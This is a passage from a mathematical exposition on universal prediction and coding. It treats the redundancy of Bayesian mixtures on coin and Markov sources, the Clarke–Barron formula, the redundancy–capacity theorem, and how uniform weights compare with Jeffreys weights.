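For a coin with uniform weights one can skip the inequalities and calculate $Q$ itself. Draw $\theta$ as a random point between 0 and 1, and simulate each toss by drawing another such point, which counts as heads if it falls to the left of $\theta$. The whole experiment then consists of $n+1$ random points, and the number of heads $k$ is the number of points to the left of the one drawn first. That point is equally likely to be in any position in the ordering, so every $k$ from 0 to $n$ has probability $\frac{1}{n+1}$. The sequences with $k$ heads, of which there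 are $\binom nk$, are equally likely too, and therefore

$$Q(z^n) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nk}.$$

For 1, 1, 0, 1 this is $\frac{1}{5\cdot 4} = \frac1{20}$, the number that Laplace's rule gave when its four forecasts were multiplied together. The rule itself follows by dividing two such probabilities. If the next toss is heads, $n$ becomes $n+1$ and $k$ becomes $k+1$, so the forecast of heads is

$$\frac{(n+1)\binom nk}{(n+2)\binom{n+1}{k+1}} = \frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

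because $\binom{n+1}{k+1} = \frac{n+1}{k+1}\binom nk$. With $S$ possible outcomes instead of two, uniform weights lead in the same way to the forecast $\frac{k+1}{n+S}$ for an outcome that has come up $k$ times.

The redundancy also has an exact form. A coin with heads probability $\theta$ produces $k$ heads in total with probability $\binom nk P_\theta(z^n)$, so the ratio $P_\theta(z^n)/Q(z^n)$ is $n+1$ times that probability. Averaging its logarithm gives

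$$D(P_\theta\|Q) = \log_2(n+1) - H(K),$$

where $H(K)$ is the entropy of the number of heads. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin $H(K)$ is 6.03 bits, as much uncertainty as in a uniform choice among about 65 numbers. The mixture, however, spreads its probability evenly over all 1,001 possible counts. Its redundancy is the logarithm of the ratio, 3.94 bits. The range of likely counts grows like $\sqrt n$ while the number of possible counts grows like $n$, and this is where the factor of one half comes from. (A coin that always lands heads has only one possible count, so its redundancy is the full $\log_2(n+1)$. The general formula excludes such extreme cases.)

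### The Clarke–Barron formula

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the constant for smooth families in general. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that the redundancy of the mixture is $\frac d2\log n$ plus a constant. Written out in full, the result is

$$D(P_\theta\|Q) = \frac d2\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac12\log_2\det I(\theta) + \log_2\frac{1}{w(\theta)} + o(1),$$

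where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. With several parameters $I(\theta)$ is a matrix, and its determinant measures the combined sharpness in all directions. For the coin with uniform weights $\det I(\theta)$ is $\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$ and $w(\theta)$ is 1.

Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, list the conditions. The rounds are independent, the probabilities vary smoothly with $\theta$, and the true $\theta$ lies in the interior of the parameter set. The density $w$ is continuous and positive at $\theta$. The Fisher information matrix exists and is positive definite, so moving $\theta$ in any direction changes the source at a noticeable rate. *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* looks for a quantum counterpart of the formula, and its comparison with the classical case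 fails on the boundary, which shows why the interior condition matters.

A calculation known as Laplace's method explains where the terms come from. Take one parameter, and let $\hat\theta$ be the value that fits the observed sequence best. Near $\hat\theta$ the probability of the data is approximately a bell curve,

$$P_\theta(z^n) \approx P_{\hat\theta}(z^n)\,e^{-nI(\theta-\hat\theta)^2/2}.$$

The area under this curve is $\sqrt{2\pi/(nI)}$ times its height. The curve is so narrow for large $n$ that $w$ hardly varies across it, which gives

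$$Q(z^n) \approx P_{\hat\theta}(z^n)\,w(\hat\theta)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{nI}}.$$

So the mixture loses about $\frac12\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12\log_2 I + \log_2\frac1w$ bits more than the best source in hindsight. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) uses the same approximation for $d$ parameters. But redundancy compares the mixture with the true source, which does slightly worse than $\hat\theta$ because $\hat\theta$ was chosen to fit the data. On average the difference is $\frac12\log_2 e \approx 0.72$ bits per parameter, and subtracting it turns $2\pi$ into $2\pi e$. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes use the same argument for finite alphabets, but according to them, making it rigorous is far from trivial.

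The region argument gives the right growth rate but too large a constant. Here are the numbers for a fair coin and uniform weights:

| Tosses | Best bound from a region (bits) | Haussler and Opper's smoother bound (bits) | Actual redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.05 | 3.01 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 3.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.69 | 9.64 | 8.92 |

With one parameter the region argument overshoots by about 1.77 bits, and the gap does not grow with $n$. Some of it comes from the sharp edges of the region, since a source just outside counts for nothing and one just inside counts in full. Haussler and Opper instead count every source but discount it by how badly it predicts, which gives the bound

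$$D(P_{\theta_0}\|Q) \le -\log_2\int w(\theta)\,2^{-n D_1(P_{\theta_0}\|P_\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

This bound is still $d/2$ nats too large, or 0.72 bits for one parameter, because it centres the discount on the true source. The mixture's posterior weights concentrate around $\hat\theta$, which fits the data a little better than the true source does.

The weights enter the formula through $\log_2\frac{1}{w(\theta)}$, which does not depend on $n$. Halving the density at the true $\theta$ eventually adds one bit, much as halving a weight did for a list.

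A learner who puts uniform weights on $\theta^{10}$ instead of $\theta$ has density $10\theta^9$ on $\theta$. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, this learner forecasts heads with probability $\frac{k+10}{n+11}$, which is Laplace's rule with nine extra heads counted before the first toss. At $\theta = \frac12$ the density is about 0.02, so on a fair coin the learner ends up about 5.7 bits behind Laplace's rule, whether there are ten thousand tosses or a billion. On a coin with heads probability 0.9 the density is 3.9, and the learner ends up 2 bits ahead. The two choices of weights differ by only a few bits on coins like these, but the gap can be large where the density is tiny. On a coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses, the density is about $10^{-17}$ and the learner eventually falls 56 bits behind.

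Merhav and Feder conclude that for smooth parametric families, any well-behaved density bounded away from zero achieves the leading term, so the designer can choose one that makes the integral easy. They add that in more general families the choice of density can matter much more.

### Parameters that cost more or less than usual

The factor $\frac12$ reflects the accuracy $1/\sqrt n$, and some parameters can be estimated more accurately. Haussler and Opper give an example in which every outcome $y$ is larger than an unknown threshold $\theta$ and has density $e^{-(y-\theta)}$, as waiting times with an unknown minimum might. (When outcomes are continuous, densities replace probabilities in the definition of regret.) A learner who sets the threshold too low by $\delta$ loses only $\delta$ nats per round, but setting it too high gives density zero to outcomes that occur, so the divergence is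 infinite.

The region argument still works if the region extends only downwards from the true threshold. The loss now grows in proportion to the distance rather than its square, so the best region has width $1/n$, and its weight adds $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant to the redundancy. Haussler and Opper also find this rate, which is twice the rate for a smooth one-parameter family. Total redundancy is higher for a parameter that is easier to learn because redundancy measures the disadvantage against someone who already knows $\theta$, and that knowledge is worth more when the data depend more precisely on $\theta$.

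At the other extreme, a parameter may hardly matter. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, studies yes-or-no events whose odds depend on many past inputs, each with an unknown coefficient. If the learner knows that one coefficient lies between $-r$ and $r$ and affects $n$ of the forecasts, a mixture with Gaussian weights loses at most $\frac12\log_2(1+nr^2)$ bits because of that coefficient. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $r = 1$, this bound is 4.98 bits, the same as $\frac12\log_2 n$ to two decimals. For $r = 0.01$ it is 0.07 bits, because a thousand observations are too few to distinguish such a small coefficient from zero, and a learner who ignored it would lose very little. For larger coefficients, Aggarwal interprets the loss as the logarithm of the ratio between the coefficient's possible range and $1/\sqrt n$, the accuracy with which it can be estimated.

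### The cost of one more round

How much does the learner's ignorance still cost in round $n$? An estimate of one parameter from $n$ observations has an expected squared error of about $\frac{1}{nI}$. The divergence caused by an error is $I/2$ nats times its square. The Fisher information cancels, and what remains is $\frac{1}{2n}$ nats per parameter. For $d$ parameters the expected extra loss in round $n$ is therefore about

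$$\frac{d}{2n}\text{ nats} \approx \frac{0.72\,d}{n}\text{ bits}.$$

Adding this up over the rounds gives $\frac d2\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$, which is $\frac d2\ln n$ plus a constant and agrees with the total. After 1,000 tosses of a coin, the expected log loss of the next forecast is about 0.0007 bits higher than it would be for someone who knew $\theta$. The average over the thousand tosses is higher, 0.0039 bits, because the learner does worst at the start. Half of the $\frac d2\log n$ comes from the first $\sqrt n$ rounds, so over a million tosses the first thousand contribute nearly half of the total.

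### Sources with memory

So far the rounds have been independent, which letters and weather are not. A *Markov chain* with memory $m$ is a source in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $m$ symbols. With $S$ symbols there are $S^m$ possible recent pasts, or contexts, and each has its own distribution with $S-1$ free probabilities. This makes

$$d = (S-1)S^m$$

parameters. Atteson (1999), in *The asymptotic redundancy of Bayes rules for Markov chains*, extended Clarke and Barron's analysis to such chains for any fixed memory and finite alphabet, so the redundancy is again $\frac d2\log n$ plus a constant. Atteson's derivation even allows true sources that are not Markov chains of the assumed memory, provided that the dependence between distant parts of the sequence fades in a suitable sense.

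A mixture with independent uniform weights for each context is easy to use because it applies Laplace's rule to each context separately. For example, a model of wet and dry days with a memory of one day has two unknown parameters, the chance of rain after a wet day and the chance after a dry one. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, about 40% of days are wet, so over ten years the learner sees about 1,460 days that follow a wet day and 2,190 that follow a dry one. The Clarke–Barron formula, applied to each context with its own number of days, gives a total redundancy of about 9 bits. A forecaster who knows the overall frequency of rain but ignores yesterday's weather loses 0.185 bits a day, or 676 bits over the ten years.

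Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper bound with the same three terms for many other forms of dependence and for sources that change over time, using the Fisher information averaged over the $n$ rounds. Their bound has $2\pi$ where Clarke and Barron have $2\pi e$, so it is larger by $d/2$ nats. Their conditions are mild, mainly that the divergence per round varies smoothly around the true parameter, uniformly in $n$. The bound also applies when the learner predicts labels from inputs such as air pressure readings without modeling the inputs.

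For Markov chains, the $\frac{d}{2n}$ rule can underestimate the worst-case loss in a single round. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (Han, Jana and Wu, 2021) studies how well one can predict the next state after observing a chain with $S$ states for $n$ steps. For three or more states, as long as $S$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$, the best achievable worst-case loss is of order $\frac{S^2}{n}\log\frac{n}{S^2}$. The rule would suggest $\frac{S^2}{n}$, without the logarithm. The larger loss is compatible with the bound on total redundancy because the worst chain can be different for each $n$. If the mixture lost that much on a single chain in every round, its total loss would grow like $(\log n)^2$, faster than the total redundancy can.

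Longer memory also multiplies the number of parameters. Shannon's alphabet of 26 letters and a space has $S = 27$, and for a text of a million symbols the leading term comes to:

| Memory (symbols) | Parameters $d$ | $\frac d2\log_2 n$ (bits) | Per symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 259 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 702 | 6,996 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 18,954 | 188,892 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 511,758 | 5.1 million | 5.1 |

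The last row cannot be right, since a learner who gives every symbol probability 1/27 loses only 4.75 bits per symbol in total. The formula applies to large $n$ for a fixed family, and a million symbols is not large for a family with half a million parameters. The text has only about two symbols per parameter, and many contexts never occur in it.

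## Can any other predictor do better?

On a smooth family with $d$ parameters, the mixture loses about $\frac d2\log_2 n$ bits relative to a forecaster who knows the true source. This loss might be unavoidable for anyone who doesn't know $\theta$, or a cleverer method than averaging might lose less. A rival method can be any distribution $Q$ over sequences, which includes plug-in rules, compression programs and a gambler's hunch about streaks. No rival can save more than a fraction of a bit in the worst case on a list of sources that are easy to tell apart, by the earlier argument from testing. That argument does not settle whether a rival can do better on coins, where neighbouring sources are almost impossible to tell apart.

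### Some mixture is at least as good as any rival

Suppose a learner expects streaks. It gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss, and after that it always gives probability 3/4 to a repeat of the last result. Over three tosses, heads, heads, tails gets probability $\frac12\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac14 = \frac3{32}$, and heads, tails, heads gets $\frac1{32}$. But every coin, whatever its bias, gives these two sequences the same probability, so favoring one over the other doesn't help the learner predict tosses from this family.

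An equal-weight mixture of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.163 and 0.837, does better than the streak learner. If all three tosses agree, the mixture loses 1.76 bits and the streak learner loses 1.83. If one toss differs from the other two, the mixture loses 3.87 bits and the streak learner loses 3.94 on average over the possible orders. The mixture therefore loses 0.07 bits less on average, whatever the coin's bias.

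Something similar is possible against any rival. Merhav and Feder, in their survey, call it the first fundamental justification of mixtures: for every $Q$ there is a mixture $Q'$ of the family with

$$D(P_\theta\|Q') \le D(P_\theta\|Q) \quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ at once.}$$

To find $Q'$, look among all the mixtures for the one closest to the rival, meaning the one with the smallest divergence $D(Q'\|Q)$. Blending in a little of any source $P_\theta$ gives $(1-t)Q' + tP_\theta$, which is again a mixture and so cannot be closer to $Q$. The divergence from $Q$ therefore does not fall as $t$ rises from zero. Taking the derivative at $t=0$ turns this into

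$$\sum_{z^n} P_\theta(z^n)\log_2\frac{Q'(z^n)}{Q(z^n)} \;\ge\; D(Q'\|Q) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left side equals $D(P_\theta\|Q) - D(P_\theta\|Q')$, the amount $Q'$ saves on source $\theta$. This saving is at least $D(Q'\|Q)$ for every source, and in the streak example that is the 0.07 bits.

Anyone looking for the best predictor can restrict the search to mixtures and choose only the weights. Some mixtures are still bad predictors. The two-coin mixture, for example, would do terribly on a long sequence of fair coin flips.

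### A game against nature

One way to choose them is to treat prediction as a game. The predictor picks $Q$, an opponent whom statisticians call nature picks the source, and the predictor pays nature the redundancy $D(P_\theta\|Q)$. If the predictor has to move first, nature responds with the worst source for that $Q$. The least the predictor can then get away with is the capacity of the family,

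$$C(n) = \min_Q \max_\theta D(P_\theta\|Q).$$

Now let nature move first. Nature announces weights $w$ and will draw $\theta$ from them, and the predictor answers with a $Q$. The average payment splits into two parts:

$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,D(P_\theta\|Q) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,D(P_\theta\|Q_w) + D(Q_w\|Q),$$

where $Q_w$ is the mixture with weights $w$. The last term is zero if $Q = Q_w$ and positive otherwise, so the best answer to nature's weights is the mixture with the same weights. What the predictor still has to pay is the *mutual information* $I_w$ between $\theta$ and the data, the average number of bits that the data reveal about $\theta$. This fits the earlier result that the regret against a source is the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has grown. The weights that make $I_w$ largest are the *least favourable weights*.

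A player who moves second has more to go on, so $I_w$ can never exceed $C(n)$, whichever weights nature announces. The redundancy–capacity theorem states that with the least favourable weights the two are equal:

$$C(n) = \max_w I_w.$$

So neither player gains by moving second. It remains to show that the mixture with the least favourable weights $w^*$ never pays more than $I_{w^*}$. Pick any source $\theta$, and move a small fraction $t$ of the total weight to it. Call the new mixture $Q_t$. The old weights cost any predictor at least $I_{w^*}$ on average, including one who uses $Q_t$, so the new mutual information is at least

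$$(1-t)\,I_{w^*} + t\,D(P_\theta\|Q_t).$$

It is at most $I_{w^*}$, the maximum, so $D(P_\theta\|Q_t) \le I_{w^*}$. Letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $D(P_\theta\|Q_{w^*}) \le I_{w^*}$. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2025) gives a similar proof by contradiction.

Davisson defined both versions of the game. According to Shayovitz and Feder, in *Redundancy Capacity Theorem for On-Line Learning*, three groups then found the theorem independently: Robert Gallager in an unpublished manuscript of 1979, Boris Ryabko in the same year, and Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia in 1980. The word "capacity" comes from Shannon's theory of communication. You can send a message by choosing a coin and letting the receiver watch $n$ tosses of it, and the largest mutual information is the capacity of this channel. A family that would make a good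 channel is therefore hard to predict, because its members produce clearly different data.

Suppose there is a single toss and the family contains all coins. A forecast of 1/2 has its largest expected excess loss, 1 bit, when the coin is two-headed or two-tailed. If the coin is drawn with equal probability from those two, even a predictor that knows this can do no better than forecast 1/2, and its excess loss is again 1 bit. So $C(1) = 1$. If the family contains only the three coins 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the least favourable weights for one toss are 1/2 on each outer coin and 0 on the fair one. The resulting forecast is 1/2, which has an excess loss of 0.278 bits on either outer coin and none on the fair coin. As the number of tosses grows and the coins become easy to tell apart, the least favourable weights approach 1/3 each.

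### Lower bounds from any weights

The mutual information under any weights is a lower bound on $C(n)$, so we can use the theorem without finding the least favourable weights. For 1,000 tosses, uniform weights on all coins give a mutual information of about 4.4 bits, so every predictor loses at least that much on some coin.

Bondaschi and Gastpar use uniform weights in this way for a learner who has already seen $n$ practice runs from the same coin and must now predict a new run of the same length. When the runs are long, the least possible worst-case redundancy on the new run is about $\frac12\log_2(1+\frac1n)$ bits, which doesn't depend on the length of the runs. This is half a bit after one practice run and 0.007 bits after a hundred. Simple rules such as Laplace's reach this bound on coins whose bias is not too close to 0 or 1.

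Shayovitz and Feder extend the theorem to predictions that come with outside information. In their example, the learner predicts the winners of horse races and knows whether each day is sunny or rainy. The family has one unknown source for each kind of weather. The minimax redundancy is the sum of the two capacities, and the optimal predictor runs a separate mixture for each kind of weather. This is a little surprising, because the weather may not affect the races, and pooling the records would then help. But the optimal predictor is designed for the worst case, so it keeps the records separate, just as the Markov predictor applied Laplace's rule to each context separately.

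### The least favourable weights for coins

What do nature's best weights look like? Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Binomial Channel*, worked this out in detail for $n$ tosses of a coin whose heads probability can be anything from 0 to 1. For up to three tosses they have exact answers:

| Tosses | Least favourable weights | $C(n)$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 on $\theta=0$ and 1/2 on $\theta=1$ | 1 |
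| 2 | 15/34 on $\theta=0$, 4/34 on $\theta=1/2$, 15/34 on $\theta=1$ | $\log_2\frac{17}8 \approx 1.09$ |
| 3 | 15/38 on $\theta=0$, 8/38 on $\theta=1/2$, 15/38 on $\theta=1$ | $\log_2\frac{19}8 \approx 1.25$ |

Weights are optimal if the mixture has the same redundancy (expected extra bits) on every coin with positive weight and no larger redundancy on any other coin. With the weights for two tosses, the mixture gives two heads probability 8/17, so its redundancy on the two-headed coin is $\log_2\frac{17}8 \approx 1.09$ bits. Its redundancy on the fair coin is the same, since $\frac12\log_2\frac{17}{32} + \frac12\log_2\frac{17}2 = \log_2\frac{17}8$. A 0.8 coin has no weight, and the redundancy on it is only 0.92 bits.

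No predictor has a smaller worst-case redundancy over two tosses than the mixture with these weights, with the worst case taken over all coins. The weights would still be absurd as beliefs, since they allow only coins that are two-headed, two-tailed or exactly fair, and after one head the mixture gives another head probability 16/17.

For every $n$, the least favourable weights are symmetric around 1/2 and positive on only finitely many coins, including the two-headed and two-tailed coins. The mixture's expected excess loss on the two-headed coin is therefore exactly $C(n)$. Since that coin always produces a run of $n$ heads, $C(n)$ is the mixture's loss on that run. Favano and colleagues also proved that these weights are unique. The proof is not immediate because different weights can produce the same mixture. For a single toss, for example, any symmetric weighting forecasts 1/2.

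At least $2^{C(n)}$ coins must get a share. The redundancy of a coin with weight $w$ is at most $\log_2\frac1w$, and here it is exactly $C(n)$, so no coin can have more weight than $2^{-C(n)}$, and the weights must sum to 1. For 1,000 tosses this means at least 24 coins. In general this lower bound is of order $\sqrt n$, the same order as the number of coins that can be told apart with $n$ tosses. The 2026 paper raises the lower bound to order $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$ and lowers the upper bound from $n+1$ to about $\frac n2 + 2$, which is 502 for 1,000 tosses. An earlier conjecture, based on numerical evidence, puts the number at order $n^{3/4}$, which is between the two bounds.

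The capacity itself is

$$C(n) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{n\pi}{2e} + o(1).$$

For 1,000 tosses the formula gives 4.59 bits, and the paper's explicit bounds place the true value between 4.56 and 5.38. Both the growth rate of $\frac12\log_2 n$ and the constant are now known, so the mixture's loss grows no faster than necessary.

The exact least favourable weights are awkward to use in practice because they depend on the length of the game, $n$, which the learner would have to know in advance. Merhav and Feder recommend looking for a fixed density that comes close for large $n$. For smooth families, Jeffreys weights, which are proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, are one such density.

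### Most sources cost nearly as much as the worst

A worst-case bound doesn't rule out a predictor that loses $C(n)$ bits on a few sources and almost nothing on the rest, and many people would prefer it to the mixture. Rissanen (1984), in *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation*, ruled out such predictors for smooth parametric families. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, every predictor has redundancy at least $(1-\varepsilon)\frac d2\log_2 n$, except on a set of parameters whose volume shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

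Merhav and Feder (1995), in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding*, proved a counterpart for general families, with the capacity in place of $\frac d2\log_2 n$. For any predictor $Q$ and any $k > 0$,

$$D(P_\theta\|Q) \ge C(n) - k$$

for every $\theta$ outside a set whose total weight, under the least favourable weights, is less than $e\cdot 2^{-k}$. If the capacity is 7,000 bits, then every predictor loses at least 6,990 bits on all but 0.3% of the sources, measured by weight. For the coin family the capacity is so small that the theorem is less impressive. Over 1,000 tosses, $k=3$ leaves a floor of about 1.6 bits and allows exceptions with a third of the weight.

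Merhav and Feder describe nearly all the sources as lying close to the surface of a sphere, measured by divergence, with radius $C(n)$ and the best mixture at its centre. They find this surprising because the theorem assumes almost nothing about the family. Beirami and Fekri (2011) studied how long sequences must be before this happens. They drew $\theta$ from Jeffreys weights and bounded the probability that the redundancy falls below $(1-\varepsilon)\frac d2\log_2 n$. Their results confirm that for large $n$ and $d$ the minimax redundancy is a good estimate of the redundancy for most sources.

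The theorem can leave out most of the sources. For three tosses, the least favourable weights are positive on only three coins, so a statement about "all but a small weight" of the sources says nothing about the other coins. One remedy is to measure the exceptions with smooth weights that nearly achieve the capacity. *Hierarchical Universal Coding* (Feder and Merhav, 1998) gives a more general version of the theorem, which holds for any weights $w$ and compares the rival with the mixture $Q_w$ instead of with $C(n)$.

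### Why a rival rarely wins by much

The proof is short. Suppose first that nature does draw $\theta$ from $w$ and then draws the data from $P_\theta$. The data then have the distribution $Q_w$, so the expected value of the ratio $Q(z^n)/Q_w(z^n)$ is

$$\sum_{z^n} Q_w(z^n)\,\frac{Q(z^n)}{Q_w(z^n)} \le 1.$$

The ratio of the rival's probability for the data to the mixture's is nonnegative and has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $2^k$ with probability at most $2^{-k}$. The ratio is at least $2^k$ exactly when the rival's total loss is $k$ bits or more below the mixture's. For 10 bits, the chance of this is at most about one in a thousand. The bound holds for any rival, even one that knows $w$.

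The same calculation gives a statement about each source's expected loss. Let $r(\theta)$ be the expected ratio when the data come from $P_\theta$. The average of $r(\theta)$ under $w$ is at most 1, so the sources with $r(\theta) \ge 2^k$ have total weight at most $2^{-k}$. And because an exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials,

$$2^{\,D(P_\theta\|Q_w) - D(P_\theta\|Q)} \le r(\theta).$$

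So the sources on which the rival's expected loss is lower by at least $k$ bits also have total weight at most $2^{-k}$. If $w$ is the least favourable weighting for a finite list of sources, then on every source with positive weight the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of the source itself by exactly $C(n)$, and the 1995 theorem follows without the factor $e$.

This second form applies even if $\theta$ is fixed rather than drawn from $w$. The weights then only measure the size of the set of exceptions. With uniform weights on a list, as Feder and Merhav point out, that size is the number of exceptions. On a list of 1,000 sources, a rival predictor can beat the uniform mixture by 5 bits or more on at most 31 of them. With uniform weights on a continuous parameter, the size is a length or a volume.

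Two alternatives to Laplace's rule illustrate this for coins. One always forecasts 1/2, and the other is the learner who puts uniform weights on $\theta^{10}$ instead of $\theta$.

| Lead over Laplace's rule | Largest share of coins for any rival | Always 1/2, over 1,000 tosses | Uniform on $\theta^{10}$, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit or more | 50% | 6.4% | 16.4% |
| 2 bits or more | 25% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
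| 3 bits or more | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 4 bits or more | 6.25% | none | none |

After 1,000 tosses, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 beats the uniform mixture on average only if the coin's probability of heads is between about 0.463 and 0.537. After a million tosses, that range has shrunk to about 0.35% of the coins. If the probability of heads is 0.8, the same predictor is 274 bits behind the mixture after 1,000 tosses.

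Laplace's rule also has redundancy below the capacity on some coins. On a fair coin, its redundancy over 1,000 tosses is 3.94 bits, while $C(1{,}000)$ is at least 4.56 bits. This is consistent with the strong converse, which rules out a large advantage on many sources but not a small one.

However, what counts as "a small share of the coins" depends on the choice of parameter. Laplace's rule eventually beats the learner with uniform weights on $\theta^{10}$ by at least 5.7 bits on every coin with heads probability $\theta$ below 1/2. These coins are half of all coins when measured by $\theta$ but a tiny share when measured by $\theta^{10}$, and the loss still matters to someone predicting an ordinary coin.

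## How much is lost by making the weights uniform?

For coins, the weights that minimise the worst-case redundancy are positive on only a limited set of coins and change with the number of tosses, so hardly anyone predicts with them. Uniform weights are much easier to use and lead to Laplace's rule. To measure how much redundancy they add, we need a benchmark that is nearly optimal but simple enough to calculate with.

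### Weights that make every source cost the same

In the Clarke–Barron formula, the weights affect the redundancy only through the term

$$\log_2\frac{\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}}{w(\theta)}.$$

The weights have a fixed total, so lowering this term for one source raises it for another. Its largest value is smallest when the ratio is the same for every source, that is, when $w(\theta)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$. These are the *Jeffreys weights*, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for a different reason.

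For a coin, $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$ is $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, and the area under this curve is $\pi$. The Jeffreys weights are therefore

$$w(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}},$$

and they bring the cost on every coin strictly between the two extremes to $\frac12\log_2\frac{n\pi}{2e}$ bits, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. This is also the formula for the capacity. In fact, Favano and colleagues obtain their lower bound on the capacity by calculating the mutual information for Jeffreys weights.

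The mixture is as easy to use as Laplace's rule. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses it forecasts heads with probability

$$\frac{k+\frac12}{n+1}.$$

This is the *add-½ rule*, also called the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule after the two information theorists who introduced it to coding. More generally, weights proportional to $[\theta(1-\theta)]^{\beta-1}$ give the forecast $\frac{k+\beta}{n+2\beta}$, which adds $\beta$ imaginary heads and $\beta$ imaginary tails to the data. Uniform weights have $\beta = 1$ and Jeffreys weights have $\beta = \frac12$. Merhav and Feder show that with $S$ possible outcomes, Jeffreys weights give the forecast $\frac{k+1/2}{n+S/2}$ for an outcome that has come up $k$ times.

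Adding ½ instead of 1 to each count makes the forecasts respond faster to the data. After one head, the probability of another is 2/3 under Laplace's rule and 3/4 under the add-½ rule. On the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 the add-½ forecasts multiply to $\frac12\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac16\cdot\frac58 = \frac5{128}$, a loss of 4.68 bits, compared with 4.32 for Laplace's rule. On 1, 1, 1, 1 the add-½ rule does better, losing 1.87 bits compared with 2.32.

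### One hundred tosses

The expected extra loss over 100 tosses, compared with a forecaster who knows the coin, is as follows:

| Heads probability | Uniform weights (bits) | Jeffreys weights (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 2.92 |
| 0.01 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| 0 | 6.66 | 4.15 |

The capacity formula gives a loss of 2.93 bits for this length. Jeffreys weights lose about that much, except on coins that almost always land on the same side. Uniform weights lose less than that on the fair coin but much more on those biased coins.

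The differences come from the probabilities the two mixtures give to each number of heads. The uniform mixture gives each of the 101 possible counts probability 0.0099. The Jeffreys mixture gives 50 heads probability 0.0063 and no heads probability 0.056. It moves probability from the middle counts to the extreme ones because a coin whose probability of heads is near 0 or 1 has counts in a narrow range, which makes it easy to tell from coins with similar probabilities.

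For long games, the uniform mixture beats the Jeffreys mixture when the Jeffreys density is below 1, which happens when the probability of heads $\theta$ is between 0.114 and 0.886. This interval covers 77% of the possible values of $\theta$. The uniform mixture's lead is largest for the fair coin, at $\log_2\frac\pi2 \approx 0.65$ bits, but its deficit outside the interval has no upper limit.

If someone draws the coin uniformly, the uniform mixture is the best predictor on average, and the Jeffreys mixture loses 0.19 bits more over 100 tosses. In the long run this becomes

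$$\int_0^1 \log_2\!\left(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}\right)d\theta = \log_2\pi - \log_2 e \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}.$$

If the coin comes from the Jeffreys distribution instead, it is the uniform mixture that loses more, by 0.35 bits in the long run.

Uniform weights also fall short of the capacity by the same 0.21 bits, so they are not quite least favourable. The Jeffreys mixture needs about $C(n)$ extra bits on every coin that is not extreme, so its average over uniformly drawn coins is also about $C(n)$. The uniform mixture's average over the same coins is 0.21 bits lower, and this average is the mutual information between a uniformly drawn coin and the data. The shortfall is the same for ten thousand tosses as for ten billion.

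With more outcomes, the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The same integral gives 0.98 bits for a six-sided die and 4.9 bits for Shannon's 27 symbols, or about 0.19 bits per parameter. For a text of a million independent symbols, the 4.9 bits are added to a redundancy whose leading term is 259 bits.

### The edge of the range

On a coin that never lands heads, the uniform mixture loses exactly $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which grows twice as fast as its loss on a coin whose probability of heads is strictly between 0 and 1. The Jeffreys mixture loses about $\frac12\log_2(\pi n)$ bits on the coin that never lands heads. This loss grows at the normal rate but stays above the capacity formula by $\frac12\log_2(2e) \approx 1.22$ bits.

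| Tosses | Uniform weights, no heads (bits) | Jeffreys weights, no heads (bits) | Capacity formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.66 | 4.15 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 7.47 | 6.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 10.79 | 9.57 |

The gap between the first two columns keeps growing only if the coin never lands heads. If the coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses, the gap grows until heads start to appear and settles at about 3.3 bits. For one head in a million tosses, it settles at 8.3 bits.

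The loss at the edge is larger when several outcomes are rare at once. Suppose a learner allows for 27 symbols, and the text is the same letter a thousand times. Uniform weights lose 171 bits and Jeffreys weights lose 100. Someone compressing files that never use most of the possible symbols has good reason to prefer the add-½ rule, or an even smaller added count.

Jeffreys weights also need a correction to minimize the largest excess loss. In the game of the previous section, they are asymptotically optimal for nature, which maximizes the average excess loss, but not for the predictor, who minimizes the largest. Takeuchi and Barron describe the correction, which Barron had earlier worked out with Qun Xie. It puts somewhat more weight near the boundary, and the extra weight disappears as $n$ grows.

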